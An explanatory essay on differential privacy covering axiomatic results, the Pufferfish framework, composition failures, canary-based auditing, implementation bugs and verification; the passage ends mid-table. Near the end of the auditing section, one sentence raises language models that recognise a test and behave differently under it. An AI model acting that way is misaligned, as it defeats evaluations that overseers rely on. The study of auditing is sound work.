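Many researchers have looked for weaker definitions of privacy that protect only typical datasets instead of giving a worst-case guarantee. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) argue in *Differential privacy from axioms* that such definitions gain little if they also have to compose well.

They consider any measure that gives each algorithm a number, where lower means more private, and call an algorithm private if its number is at most 1. The measure must satisfy four axioms:

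1. **Preprocessing.** Reordering the records, or replacing their values according to a fixed rule, before running the algorithm does not make it less private.
2. **No blatant leaks.** A private algorithm does not let an attacker reconstruct 90% of the dataset. This applies when the possible values are so numerous and evenly spread that the attacker could not have guessed even one record.
3. **Strong composition.** If ℓ algorithms each have the number ε, their combination has at most about ε · ℓ^c for some c below 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The axiom covers only algorithms chosen in advance.
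4. **Linear scaling.** With k times as many records, for large enough k, some algorithm can do the same job with a number of about 1/k.

The theorem concerns statistical tasks, in which the records are independent samples from an unknown population and the algorithm must draw a conclusion about that population. Suppose an algorithm uses n records and is private under some measure that satisfies the axioms, even if it is not differentially private. Then there is an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that solves the same tasks, with a failure probability at most a constant factor higher. The new algorithm needs a number of records that is polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

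Blanc and colleagues also show that differential privacy satisfies the axioms, after combining ε and δ into a single number. Only the second axiom involves anything like a leak. They note that the axioms would be equally reasonable for any measure of algorithmic stability, meaning how little an algorithm's output depends on its particular input.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a weak form of stability. Draw two datasets independently from the same population, run the algorithm on each, and compare the distributions of its outputs. The algorithm is stable if these distributions are close on average. Blanc and colleagues show that anyone could use an unstable algorithm M to reconstruct a dataset of m records:

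1. Relabel all the possible record values at random and run M on the relabelled dataset. By the preprocessing axiom, this is no less private than running M directly.
2. Use the output as evidence about the dataset. Because M is unstable, each run helps to distinguish the true dataset from any other that differs from it in many records.
3. Repeat with new relabellings. About m log m runs provide enough evidence to find a dataset that matches the true one almost everywhere.

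Random relabelling is needed because an unstable algorithm might distinguish some pairs of datasets but not others. We can turn one dataset into a completely different one by replacing a few records at a time. M's outputs on the first and last datasets differ noticeably, so the differences between successive datasets must add up to at least that much. The relabelling makes every step equally typical, so each step contributes equally on average.

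The second axiom rules out such a reconstruction, so the combined runs must have a number above 1. Strong composition then implies that M's own number is at least about 1/m^c, so any algorithm with a lower number is stable.

A private algorithm that uses n records may have a privacy parameter ε as high as 1, but more data can lower it. By linear scaling, a version that uses m = kn records has an ε of about 1/k. This falls below 1/(kn)^c once k exceeds about n^(c/(1−c)). For c = 1/2, the exponent in advanced composition, k has to be about n. For c = 1, ε never falls far enough, so the argument works only with composition that is better than simple addition. The last step uses a 2023 method by Mark Bun and colleagues to convert a stable algorithm into a differentially private one.

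### What happens without each axiom

For each axiom, Blanc and colleagues construct a measure that satisfies the others but accepts an algorithm that hardly anyone would call private.

| Requirement dropped | An algorithm that then counts as private |
|---|---|
| Reordering records preserves privacy | Publish the first half of the dataset |
| Replacing values preserves privacy | Publish the whole dataset whenever one value makes up at least 60% of it |
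| No blatant leaks | Publish the whole dataset, always |
| Composition better than addition | Publish half the dataset, under a measure that counts the share of records used |
| Linear scaling | The same, under the square root of that measure |

These measures also allow algorithms to do things that differential privacy prevents. One example is naming a value that occurs in the population, which an algorithm can do by publishing the first record. But if there are a trillion possible values, no differentially private algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 1/(10n) can do this even half the time with n = 10,000 records.

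### Limits of the theorem

The equivalence is much too loose to guide the design of a real system. Blanc and colleagues say that the private replacement needs about n² records when c = 1/2 and the set of possible values is not too small. The replacement for an algorithm that works with 1,000 patients might then need a million. Their general bound, which also covers small sets of values, grows at least as fast as n⁶, which would mean 10¹⁸ patients in this example. The conversion may also be computationally infeasible. A weaker definition could therefore still need much less data and computation in practice.

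The theorem also assumes independent records, so it does not apply to the infectious disease example. Bai and colleagues raise this point and also note that differential privacy with δ = 0, the original definition, violates the strong composition axiom, because the total can be exactly kε, as in Steinke's example with Laplace noise. Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not fit their axioms and leave open which axioms would single it out. Weakening the axiom to allow simple addition would not solve the problem, because it would also admit the measure that lets a curator publish half the dataset.

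This objection matters little to engineers, because they can apply advanced composition to a mechanism with δ = 0 by allowing a small δ for the total. But it undermines the claim that every reasonable definition must satisfy the axioms, since few people would call the original definition unreasonable. Bai and colleagues add that definitions based on an attacker's prior beliefs almost always violate the preprocessing axiom. Replacing the values in a dataset can turn a harmless fact into one of the secrets that such a definition protects. The theorem does not rule out definitions that violate the axiom in this way.

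## Choosing what to protect: Pufferfish and the no-free-lunch theorem

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn from a person's record, but other people's records can reveal the same facts. Suppose a health agency publishes how many people in a town have a contagious disease, adding Laplace noise to the count at ε = 1. Bob lives with four relatives, and the disease spreads so easily that either all five have it or none do. An attacker knows how many people outside the household are ill and considers the two cases equally likely.

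The true count is 5 higher if the household is ill. A noisy count at or above that higher value is about 148 (e^5) times as likely if the household is ill as if it is healthy. An attacker who sees such a count becomes 99.3% certain that Bob has the disease. If Bob withdraws his record, his relatives still raise the count by 4, and the attacker can still become 98.2% certain.

The mechanism satisfies its privacy guarantee, since Bob's record multiplied the odds by only e. But the baseline, the same analysis without his record, already reveals his private information.

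### The no-free-lunch theorem

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no useful mechanism can protect people like Bob under every possible relationship between records. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish* (2014), restate this no-free-lunch theorem as an exact equivalence. Suppose a mechanism M must never change an attacker's odds about a person's record by more than a factor e^ε, whether the question is what the record contains or whether it is in the data at all. Suppose also that this must hold for every probability distribution over datasets that an attacker might believe in. M meets this requirement if and only if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ and every output ω,

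Pr[M(D₁) = ω] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) = ω]

This looks like differential privacy, but D₁ and D₂ no longer have to be neighbours. Any two different datasets differ in at least one person's record. An attacker may be sure that one of the two is the real dataset and consider them equally likely. For this attacker, learning about that person's record is the same as learning which dataset is real, so protecting the record requires that the output barely distinguish the two datasets.

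At ε = 1, the output of such a mechanism would barely distinguish a town with no cases from a town where everyone is ill. If the two were equally likely, a guess based on the output would be right at most 73.1% of the time. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, had proved the related result that an attacker with the right background knowledge can use any informative output to learn about an individual.

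The curator can also create the damaging relationship between records. Kifer and Machanavajjhala describe a table of k counts for which the curator has already published the exact sum of each adjacent pair. Anyone who learns one count can then work out all the others. If the curator now publishes every count with Laplace noise, each noisy count, combined with the published sums, gives a separate estimate of the first count, and averaging these estimates removes most of the noise. With 1,000 counts and ε = 0.1, the noise on a single count has a standard deviation of about 14, but the average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Rounding the average gives the exact first count about three times in four, and the rest of the table can then be calculated from it. This is a practical problem because statistical agencies sometimes have to publish exact totals by law or contract.

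### Does differential privacy assume independence?

Some researchers conclude from such examples that differential privacy relies on a hidden assumption. The 2012 conference version of the Pufferfish paper, *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy*, says it proves that differential privacy "assumes independence between records". The journal version describes only a connection to attackers who believe that the records are independent. The inventors of differential privacy and their allies deny that it needs this assumption.

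*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the disagreement to two meanings of "changing" a record. In its example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer also reveals something about Ada's, because he inherited genes from her. The output therefore carries information about Byron's status through both answers, and the probability of a given output can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε) depending on whether he has the disease.

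Now suppose someone changes Byron's answer on its way into the database. Ada's answer stays the same, so the output's probabilities change by at most e^ε, however closely the two are related. Tschantz and colleagues write this with the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which marks a variable that an experimenter sets by force:

Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

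Here O is the output and Dᵢ is the i-th person's entry. They prove that requiring this inequality for every population is equivalent to differential privacy with δ = 0. The proof does not assume that the records are independent.

The causal guarantee covers the entry in the database, which may differ from the fact it describes. If an experimenter could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both answers might change, and the effect on the output could again reach 2ε. Tschantz and colleagues credit Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, with the distinction between secrets "from you", which differential privacy protects, and secrets "about you".

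Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what a privacy definition should guarantee. The defenders are right that bounding the effect of contributing data requires no assumption about the population, though bounding what an attacker can infer about a person does, as the critics say. Tschantz and colleagues find a use for both views. The defenders' causal view suits a person deciding whether to take part, while the critics' view matters to the participants as a group. Bob would gain little by withdrawing from the town's disease count unless his whole household withdrew with him.

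The causal view also applies outside privacy. Tschantz and colleagues define the same bound for the effect of any variable X on any variable Y, and show that it keeps additive composition and post-processing invariance. In their view, researchers in fairness and adversarial machine learning have borrowed from differential privacy because those researchers also want to limit the size of an effect.

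The designer still has to choose what to protect. Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Deleting Bob's entries leaves their friendship in the data, where it is evidence that he joined. To hide that evidence, the designer has to limit the effect of Bob's joining, which requires a model of how friendships form.

### What a designer specifies in Pufferfish

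Pufferfish is a template for privacy definitions that state their assumptions about the data openly. The designer supplies:

- **Secrets:** statements about the data that could harm someone if an attacker learned whether they were true, such as "Bob has the disease".
- **Pairs of secrets:** statements that cannot both be true and that an attacker should be unable to tell apart.
- **Priors:** a set of probability distributions over datasets, each representing what some attacker might believe about how the data arose.

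A mechanism M satisfies the definition with parameter ε if, for every listed pair (s₁, s₂), every prior θ that gives both secrets a nonzero probability, and every output ω,

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ]

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who holds one of the listed priors can change the odds between s₁ and s₂ by at most a factor e^ε after seeing the output. Unlike in differential privacy, the probabilities come from the data as well as from the mechanism's random choices.

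The designer decides how much to hide by choosing the pairs. If the designer pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS", but includes no pair that contrasts illness with health, a mechanism may reveal that Bob is ill but not which disease he has. For a salary, the designer can pair each range of 20,000 dollars with the next one up, so that an attacker can't determine the figure more closely than that. A shipping company could treat the size of its fleet as a secret and still publish data about traffic.

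The priors determine how strong the protection is. To recover differential privacy, the designer pairs "this person's record is in the data and has value t" with "this person's record is not in the data", for every person and every t. The designer then takes as priors all the distributions in which people's records are independent. Each person may have a different chance of being in the data and a different distribution of values, so the attacker can know a great deal about individuals. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that Pufferfish with these pairs and priors is equivalent to ε-differential privacy. If the designer adds even one prior with correlated records, some ε-differentially private mechanisms no longer satisfy Pufferfish at the same ε.

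| Priors | Resulting definition |
|---|---|
| Every distribution over datasets | The no-free-lunch requirement, which rules out useful mechanisms |
| Every distribution with independent records | Differential privacy |
| Independent records from one known distribution | A weak definition that sometimes permits exact counts |

Kifer and Machanavajjhala say that a curator who is certain of a single distribution might as well publish the distribution instead of the data. They warn that a definition gives poor protection if the designer leaves out plausible priors. Experts in the subject have to choose the set of priors, and for Bob's household they would need to know how the disease spreads.

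### A mechanism that is safe only once

Pufferfish guarantees always survive post-processing, but they may not compose. Bai and colleagues describe a mechanism that leaks nothing about any individual when run once but can reveal the whole database when run twice.

Take three people with one secret bit each, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The only prior says that each bit is the result of a fair coin flip. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. On each run, the mechanism flips a coin and publishes one of two things:

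- **Output A:** the two bits x₂ ⊕ x₁ and x₃ ⊕ x₁, which show whether the second and third people match the first.
- **Output B:** the single bit x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃, which shows whether the number of ones is odd.

If the database is 101, output A is (1, 0). This leaves two possible databases, 101 and 010, and each person's bit is 1 in exactly one of them. Output B is 0, which leaves 000, 011, 101 and 110, and each person's bit is 1 in two of the four. Either way, the attacker still considers each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the Pufferfish ε is zero.

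An attacker who has both outputs can identify the database as 101, the only one on both lists. Two runs produce both outputs half the time, and seeing both takes three runs on average. Bai and colleagues give a version of the mechanism for any group of three or more people, and the average is still three runs.

The mechanism fails the second time because the first output changed what the attacker believes. After output A, the attacker knows that the bits are either 101 or 010, so the attacker no longer believes they are independent coin flips. The definition doesn't cover an attacker with these beliefs. The mechanism would have failed differential privacy from the start, since changing one person's bit changes the probability of "output B is 0" from 1/2 to 0.

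Adding more priors doesn't necessarily help. Bai and colleagues consider a curator who knows only that women make up between 35% and 65% of people with cancer and between 40% and 60% of people without it. Their general construction gives a mechanism that outputs a person's true category and a random category with the opposite cancer status, such as "a woman with cancer or a man without cancer". One run changes the odds that the person has cancer by a factor of at most 1.71, for an ε of 0.54. But a second run might output "a woman with cancer or a woman without cancer", and since the true category appears in every output, the two runs together reveal that the person is a woman with cancer.

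### Restoring composition

Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish mechanisms whose ε values add up must also satisfy inequalities much like those of differential privacy. Take a pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) and any dataset D in which s₁ is true. There must be weights βₗ, which are nonnegative and add up to 1, on the datasets Dₗ in which s₂ is true, such that for every mechanism in the collection and every output ω,

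ln Pr[M(D) = ω] ≤ ε + Σ βₗ · ln Pr[M(Dₗ) = ω]

The proof considers a curator who runs the mechanisms r times. The attacker's prior contributes a fixed amount to the total loss, while the evidence from the outputs grows with r. If the total must stay below rε for every r, the prior's share becomes negligible as r grows, leaving a condition on how the mechanisms behave on particular datasets.

The three-bit mechanism fails this condition, which requires that some database with x₁ = 0 could produce the same outputs A and B as the database 101. Only 010 gives the same output A, and its output B is different.

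If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the condition is the differential privacy inequality for D and one other dataset, although the two may differ in more than one record. Bai and colleagues also prove that a set of these inequalities, once redundant ones are removed, is preserved under post-processing only if every inequality has this simple form. So a designer who wants both composition and post-processing ends up with constraints like those of differential privacy. The axiomatic theorem of Blanc and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for independent records, but the result of Bai and colleagues also covers correlated ones. Their result applies to finite sets of datasets and to definitions without δ, and they conjecture that a similar result holds when δ is positive.

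In practice, the curator can start with an ordinary differentially private mechanism and calculate its Pufferfish ε. This requires an influence curve, a(b), which describes how far a secret's traces spread through the data. For each group size b, the curator chooses the b entries most closely tied to the secret. The value a(b) is an upper bound on the logarithm of how much more likely the remaining data can be under one secret of a pair than under the other. For any b, the mechanism then satisfies Pufferfish with

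ε_Pufferfish = b · ε + a(b)

The first term is ordinary group privacy for the b entries, and the second covers influence outside the group. Suppose Bob's illness strongly affects his household and has a slight effect on his colleagues. The figures for a mechanism with an ordinary ε of 0.1 might be:

| Group | b | a(b) | Pufferfish ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob alone | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Household | 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
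| Household and colleagues | 50 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

All three bounds are valid, so the curator can use the lowest, 0.7. A second release at the same ε raises the total to 1.2 rather than 1.4, because the curator counts a(b) only once.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on check-ins from the location app Foursquare, using it to find the three most visited types of place in each of 77 countries. Their prior was a Markov chain, in which a person's next location depends only on the current one. At a Pufferfish ε of 1, their mechanism identified the most visited type correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 46.4% for an earlier Pufferfish method. It did better because it could use a differentially private mechanism designed for rankings.

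They also allowed for errors of up to 20% in the prior's probabilities. This lowered accuracy only to 81.8% at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.5 it fell from 79.0% to 42.4%. In their formula, the allowance adds ln(1.2/0.8), or about 0.41, to a(b), which uses most of a budget of 0.5. The allowance doesn't cover every kind of error. For example, a person who goes to the same bar every Friday doesn't follow this kind of Markov chain, so the calculated ε might not hold for that habit.

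### Changing the neighbours instead of the priors

A designer can also customize differential privacy without priors, by changing which inputs count as neighbouring. Composition still holds, because its proof multiplies probability ratios for a fixed pair of inputs, and this works for any choice of pairs. *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2014) takes a related approach, in which a policy lists the secrets to protect and the facts about the data that an attacker may already know.

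*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the human judgements that companies use to train language models. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. The text is often public or written by a model, but choices on political questions can reveal the annotator's views. Jiang and colleagues therefore call two examples neighbouring if they have the same text and opposite choices. The mechanism only has to hide the choice, which is one bit per example, and this takes much less noise than hiding the text as well. They use the mechanism to train models with up to 32 billion parameters, and prove that the ε values add up when the same example is used repeatedly.

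The guarantee covers each choice separately, so it has the same weakness as the count of Bob's household. An annotator's political views may influence twenty choices, and the ε values of those choices add up, so the views get far less protection than any one choice. The designer could treat all of an annotator's choices as one record and add more noise. With a prior describing how views affect choices, the designer might need less noise, but would then have to show that the resulting mechanisms compose.

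## Testing a privacy claim by attacking it

An experiment can refute a claim of differential privacy but cannot confirm it. The definition limits how much the probability of any event can differ between neighbouring datasets, so it also limits how well any test can tell two such datasets apart. If an auditor finds one pair of neighbouring datasets and one test that does better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. Because of post-processing invariance, the test can be any computation on the output, including an attack that nobody knows how to explain.

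### From an attack to a bound on ε

The auditor usually plants an unusual record, often called a canary, in one copy of a dataset and leaves it out of another. The auditor then trains many models on each copy and runs a test that flags the models that seem to have been trained on the canary. For example, the test might flag a model whose error on the canary is below some threshold.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the test flags a model trained with the record. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a model trained without it. "The test flags the model" is an event like any other, so if the training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private,

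TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the false positive rate and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

At ε = 1 with a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 3% of models can correctly flag at most 8.2%.

The event "the test does not flag the model" gives a similar bound, ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR), where TNR and FNR are the true and false negative rates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives both bounds and takes the larger. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to these limits on the error rates. Therefore, if a privacy claim is false, some test on some pair of datasets violates the limits, but the auditor still has to find that test and pair.

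### A worked example

Suppose a company claims ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor trains 1,000 models with a planted record and 1,000 without it. The test flags 300 of the models trained with the record and 30 of those trained without it. The estimated rates are 30% and 3%, which gives an ε of ln 10, or about 2.3.

Some of that difference could be luck. Auditors usually allow for this with the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates limits on a true probability from a finite number of trials. To be 95% confident that both limits hold, the auditor gives each a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The true positive rate is then at least 27.2% and the false positive rate at most 4.3%, so ε is at least 1.85. The company's claim fails, since ε = 1 would allow a true positive rate of at most 11.6% even with the false positive rate at its upper limit.

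With fewer models, the same rates would not have refuted the claim:

| Models trained on each dataset | Flagged with the record | Flagged without it | Estimate of ε | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 2.3 | 1.85 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 2.3 | 2.16 |

The number of models also limits how large an ε the auditor can demonstrate. A perfect test on 1,000 models of each kind would show only that ε is at least 5.6. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the number of models. Even a perfect test would need about 11,000 models of each kind to demonstrate an ε of 8.

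The auditor must also choose the test before training the models used for the final measurement. Among hundreds of possible thresholds, the one that scores best may do so by chance. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) therefore fixes the test first and evaluates it on fresh samples.

### An audit that found a bug

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of private gradient descent. Its designers reported 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a very strong guarantee for a model that accurate.

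The planted record was an image of a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Tramèr and colleagues chose it from 25 candidates, picked an error threshold in further trial runs and discarded all the models from both stages. They then trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The test flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁰.

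The test missed the planted image about 95% of the time. It still refuted the claim because the bound depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, and false alarms were much rarer than detections. Tramèr and colleagues say that a far smaller audit of 1,000 models, taking about eight hours on one graphics card, would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence.

They then found the cause in the code. The program averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's gradient was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. But it calculated the sensitivity as if the division came after clipping, so it divided by 4,096 again and added noise that was 4,096 times too small. The designers acknowledged the mistake and increased the noise, which made the model considerably less accurate.

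Such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. An ordinary audit shows only that something is wrong, so they built a tool that also locates the error. It runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but substitutes the recorded outputs. Code that is supposed to use only those outputs should behave identically in both runs, so any difference reveals a leak. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changes by more than the sensitivity the program declares.

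Sometimes the code does what its designers intended, but the proof describes a slightly different algorithm. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, note that the usual proof for private gradient descent covers the noisy sum of the gradients. Many programs then divide this sum by the actual or expected batch size. The expected size is proportional to the number of records. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added record, that number is protected information, so post-processing invariance does not apply to the division.

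With four records, for example, the noise after division is 25% larger than with five. A model with thousands of weights contains thousands of samples of this noise, enough to measure its size. Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five records, and all four leaked more than their claimed guarantees allowed. Such audits are impractical for large datasets. For 60,000 images, Wang and colleagues calculated a weaker guarantee than claimed for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size, but did not prove that a violation occurs. Dividing by the expected size doesn't cause this problem if neighbouring datasets differ by one replaced record, because the number of records then stays the same.

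### Auditing with one training run

Few companies could afford to train a large model 2,000 times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace the many runs with many planted records:

1. The auditor prepares m records and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The company trains one model on its ordinary data and the included records.
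3. The auditor gives each record a score, such as how much the model's error on it fell during training.
4. The auditor guesses that the records with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and can skip the rest.
5. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

The proof uses the independence of the coins. Treating the m records as one group would give a very weak bound, since group privacy allows a total loss of mε. Before training, the odds on each coin are even. When δ is zero, seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, even for an auditor who already knows how the earlier coins landed. Each guess is therefore correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), regardless of whether the earlier guesses were correct. Randomized response reaches this limit exactly, so no general bound on the number of correct guesses could be tighter.

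If an auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are correct, the estimate of ε is ln 9, or 2.2, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.6. A positive δ adds a correction to the calculation.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 planted records. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, planting the records reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The auditor had "white-box" access, so it could see every intermediate model and insert artificial gradients. A "black-box" auditor sees only the final model and can insert only ordinary training examples. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits with black-box access give much looser bounds and may understate the risk.

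Planted records can also mask one another's effects. Suppose a mechanism publishes an exact count of the included records. An auditor who planted one record and ran the mechanism repeatedly would immediately see that it is not private. If the auditor instead plants 100 records and runs it once, the count shows how many coins landed heads but not which ones, so even the best guesses are right only about 54% of the time. A mechanism with an ε of 0.16 could allow the same accuracy. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies this kind of limit and notes that, for some algorithms, the bound seems to stay below the true ε no matter how many records the auditor plants.

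The many weights in a neural network offer a way round this problem. Steinke and colleagues gave each planted record an artificial gradient that was zero everywhere except at one weight, with a different weight for each record. Ordinary training examples are harder to separate. According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), a later variant gets better estimates by sorting the planted records into small sets, training on one record from each set and asking the auditor to guess which one was used. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar score to test algorithms that delete training data.

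### How close audits come to the proofs

According to Modi and colleagues, auditors who can insert arbitrary gradients have demonstrated privacy losses close to the proved ε of private gradient descent, in some cases within 30%. When the gap is that small, a better proof could lower ε only slightly, unless it assumed an attacker with less access.

The gap is much larger when the auditor can plant only an image and see only the final model. Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a planted image and 200 without it, all with a proved ε of 10. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the audits' estimates of ε ranged from 0.47 to 3.46, depending on the dataset and the type of image. The true ε for this kind of attacker may be well below 10, or better attacks may exist.

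Even these figures may be too high, because they rely on two shortcuts common in published audits. Modi and colleagues used the same models to choose the best test and to measure its results. They also assumed that the trade-off between false positives and false negatives has the shape produced by Gaussian noise, though they give counterexamples, including a case where only the final output is public. Choosing the test on separate models often made the bounds 3 to 10 times looser, so some of the "nearly tight" results in earlier papers deserve caution. The refutation of Backpropagation Clipping avoids both shortcuts, since Tramèr and colleagues used fresh models and made no assumption about the shape of the trade-off.

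### Why a failed attack proves little

Modi and colleagues also showed that an audit result can fall sharply while the proved guarantee stays the same. They modified private gradient descent to drop the examples with the largest gradients in each class as training proceeds. The size of each gradient depends only on the example and the privately trained model, so neighbouring datasets still differ in at most one record after the filter removes the same number of examples from each. The proved ε therefore remained 10. The change lowered the measured ε in the same audits from 0.47–3.46 to 0–0.69 and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

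A later, stronger attack on the filter planted 500 artificial gradients and another 600 pointing the opposite way to cancel them out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second, and the measured ε rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This doesn't contradict the proof, since the figure applies to the whole group of 1,100 records and the attack needs more access than the filter was meant to withstand. But someone who had seen only the earlier audits might have concluded that the filter made training almost perfectly private.

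Defences with no proof are in a worse position. HAMP, one such defence, hides how confident a model is in its answers. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only the labels the model assigns to shifted and flipped copies of an image, not its confidence. The attack identified 28.5% of the planted images with a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula above, that corresponds to an ε of about 5.7 before allowing for chance.

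More runs do not remove this uncertainty. If a mechanism publishes its whole dataset once in a million runs, an audit with 2,000 runs will miss the leak 99.8% of the time. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026), which uses a related measure of privacy loss, also finds that no useful upper bound is possible without special assumptions about the distribution of the loss, although its lower bound needs none. Testing can also miss a leak that depends on a secret key, as in the system that Bell and colleagues describe.

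An audit can refute a privacy claim or show that a proof is nearly tight, but it can't establish the guarantee because it gives only a lower bound on ε. If a proof gives ε ≤ 4 and an audit gives ε ≥ 1.8, the true value is between 1.8 and 4, as long as the proof is correct and describes the program that ran.

### What makes an audit possible

One feature auditors depend on is that the definition of differential privacy specifies two worlds that differ in a known way. An auditor can build both, and so knows which world produced each model. The comparison is harder under the Pufferfish framework, because the auditor would also have to draw datasets from one of the framework's listed priors.

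The definition also gives the auditor a number to exceed. A company that claims ε = 0.21 cannot dispute whether a true positive rate of 5% breaks its promise, as it could if it had promised only to "protect privacy".

The auditor can run the mechanism again with fresh randomness, or plant enough independent records in the data to get the same information from one run. Someone who has only the finished weights can do neither. The mechanism must also behave the same way under test as in normal use, which is usually a safe assumption for a training program but not for a language model that can recognize a test.

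## Proofs of privacy that a computer can check

Only a proof can establish a privacy guarantee, but experts have published proofs of privacy that turned out to be wrong. The best-known errors concern the sparse vector technique. Suppose a hospital wants to learn which of thousands of counts from its patient records exceed 500. A program using the technique adds noise to the threshold once and fresh noise to each count, and it reports only whether each noisy count reaches the noisy threshold. It stops after c reports of "above". In a correct version, reports of "below" add nothing to the privacy loss, so the hospital can check any number of counts as long as few exceed 500.

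Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared six versions, each with a claimed guarantee of ε:

| Version | Main difference | True guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues' own | None | ε |
| Dwork and Roth's textbook | More noise than necessary | ε |
| Lecture notes, 2011 | Publishes the noisy count instead of "above" | No finite ε |
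| Search for frequent itemsets, 2014 | Noise on the counts doesn't grow with c | (1 + 6c)ε/4 |
| Feature selection, 2014 | No noise on the counts, no limit on "above" | No finite ε |
| Publishing high-dimensional data, 2015 | No limit on "above", and noise that doesn't grow | No finite ε |

The itemset search used values of c from 50 to 400. At c = 50, its true ε is about 75 times the claimed one.

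A small example shows why the feature-selection version fails. Suppose two counts are 4 and 5 on one dataset and 5 and 4 on a neighbouring one. If the noisy threshold is between 4 and 5, the first dataset gives "below, above". The second dataset cannot give that output, because the threshold would have to be above 5 and no higher than 4.

*On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) reported that several of these variants were not private, but Lyu and colleagues found an error in that proof too. Audits can catch such mistakes. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) applied a statistical test to both correct and incorrect versions.

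### Noise that a computer can't represent

A correct privacy proof may not describe the program that runs. Laplace noise can take any real value, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) credits Ilya Mironov with showing in 2012 how this mismatch can destroy the privacy guarantee.

As a simplified example, suppose a program imitates Laplace noise of scale 1 by drawing a random whole number k from 1 to 1,000 and then adding or subtracting ln(k/1000). True counts of 7 and 8 can never produce the same output, even though a graph of the noise would look right, because an overlap would require e to be a ratio of whole numbers, which it isn't. With exact arithmetic, anyone who sees the output can work out the true count. Real programs draw from far more values, and rounding makes many of the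 outputs overlap, but some outputs may still be possible under only one of the two counts.

### Comparing two runs line by line

Most program verification concerns one run at a time. For example, a single run that divides by zero refutes the claim that a program never does so. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, contrasts this with the claim that a phone never uses more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode. Refuting that claim requires two runs with the same actions, one in each mode. The claim describes a relational property, which is a property of pairs of runs.

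Differential privacy is relational because it compares a program's behaviour on neighbouring datasets. A verifier doesn't have to work out both output distributions in full, however. Both runs execute the same program, so the verifier can go through it one line at a time, keeping track of how far each variable can differ between the runs and how much ε the program has spent:

| Line | Difference between the runs | ε spent so far |
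|---|---|---|
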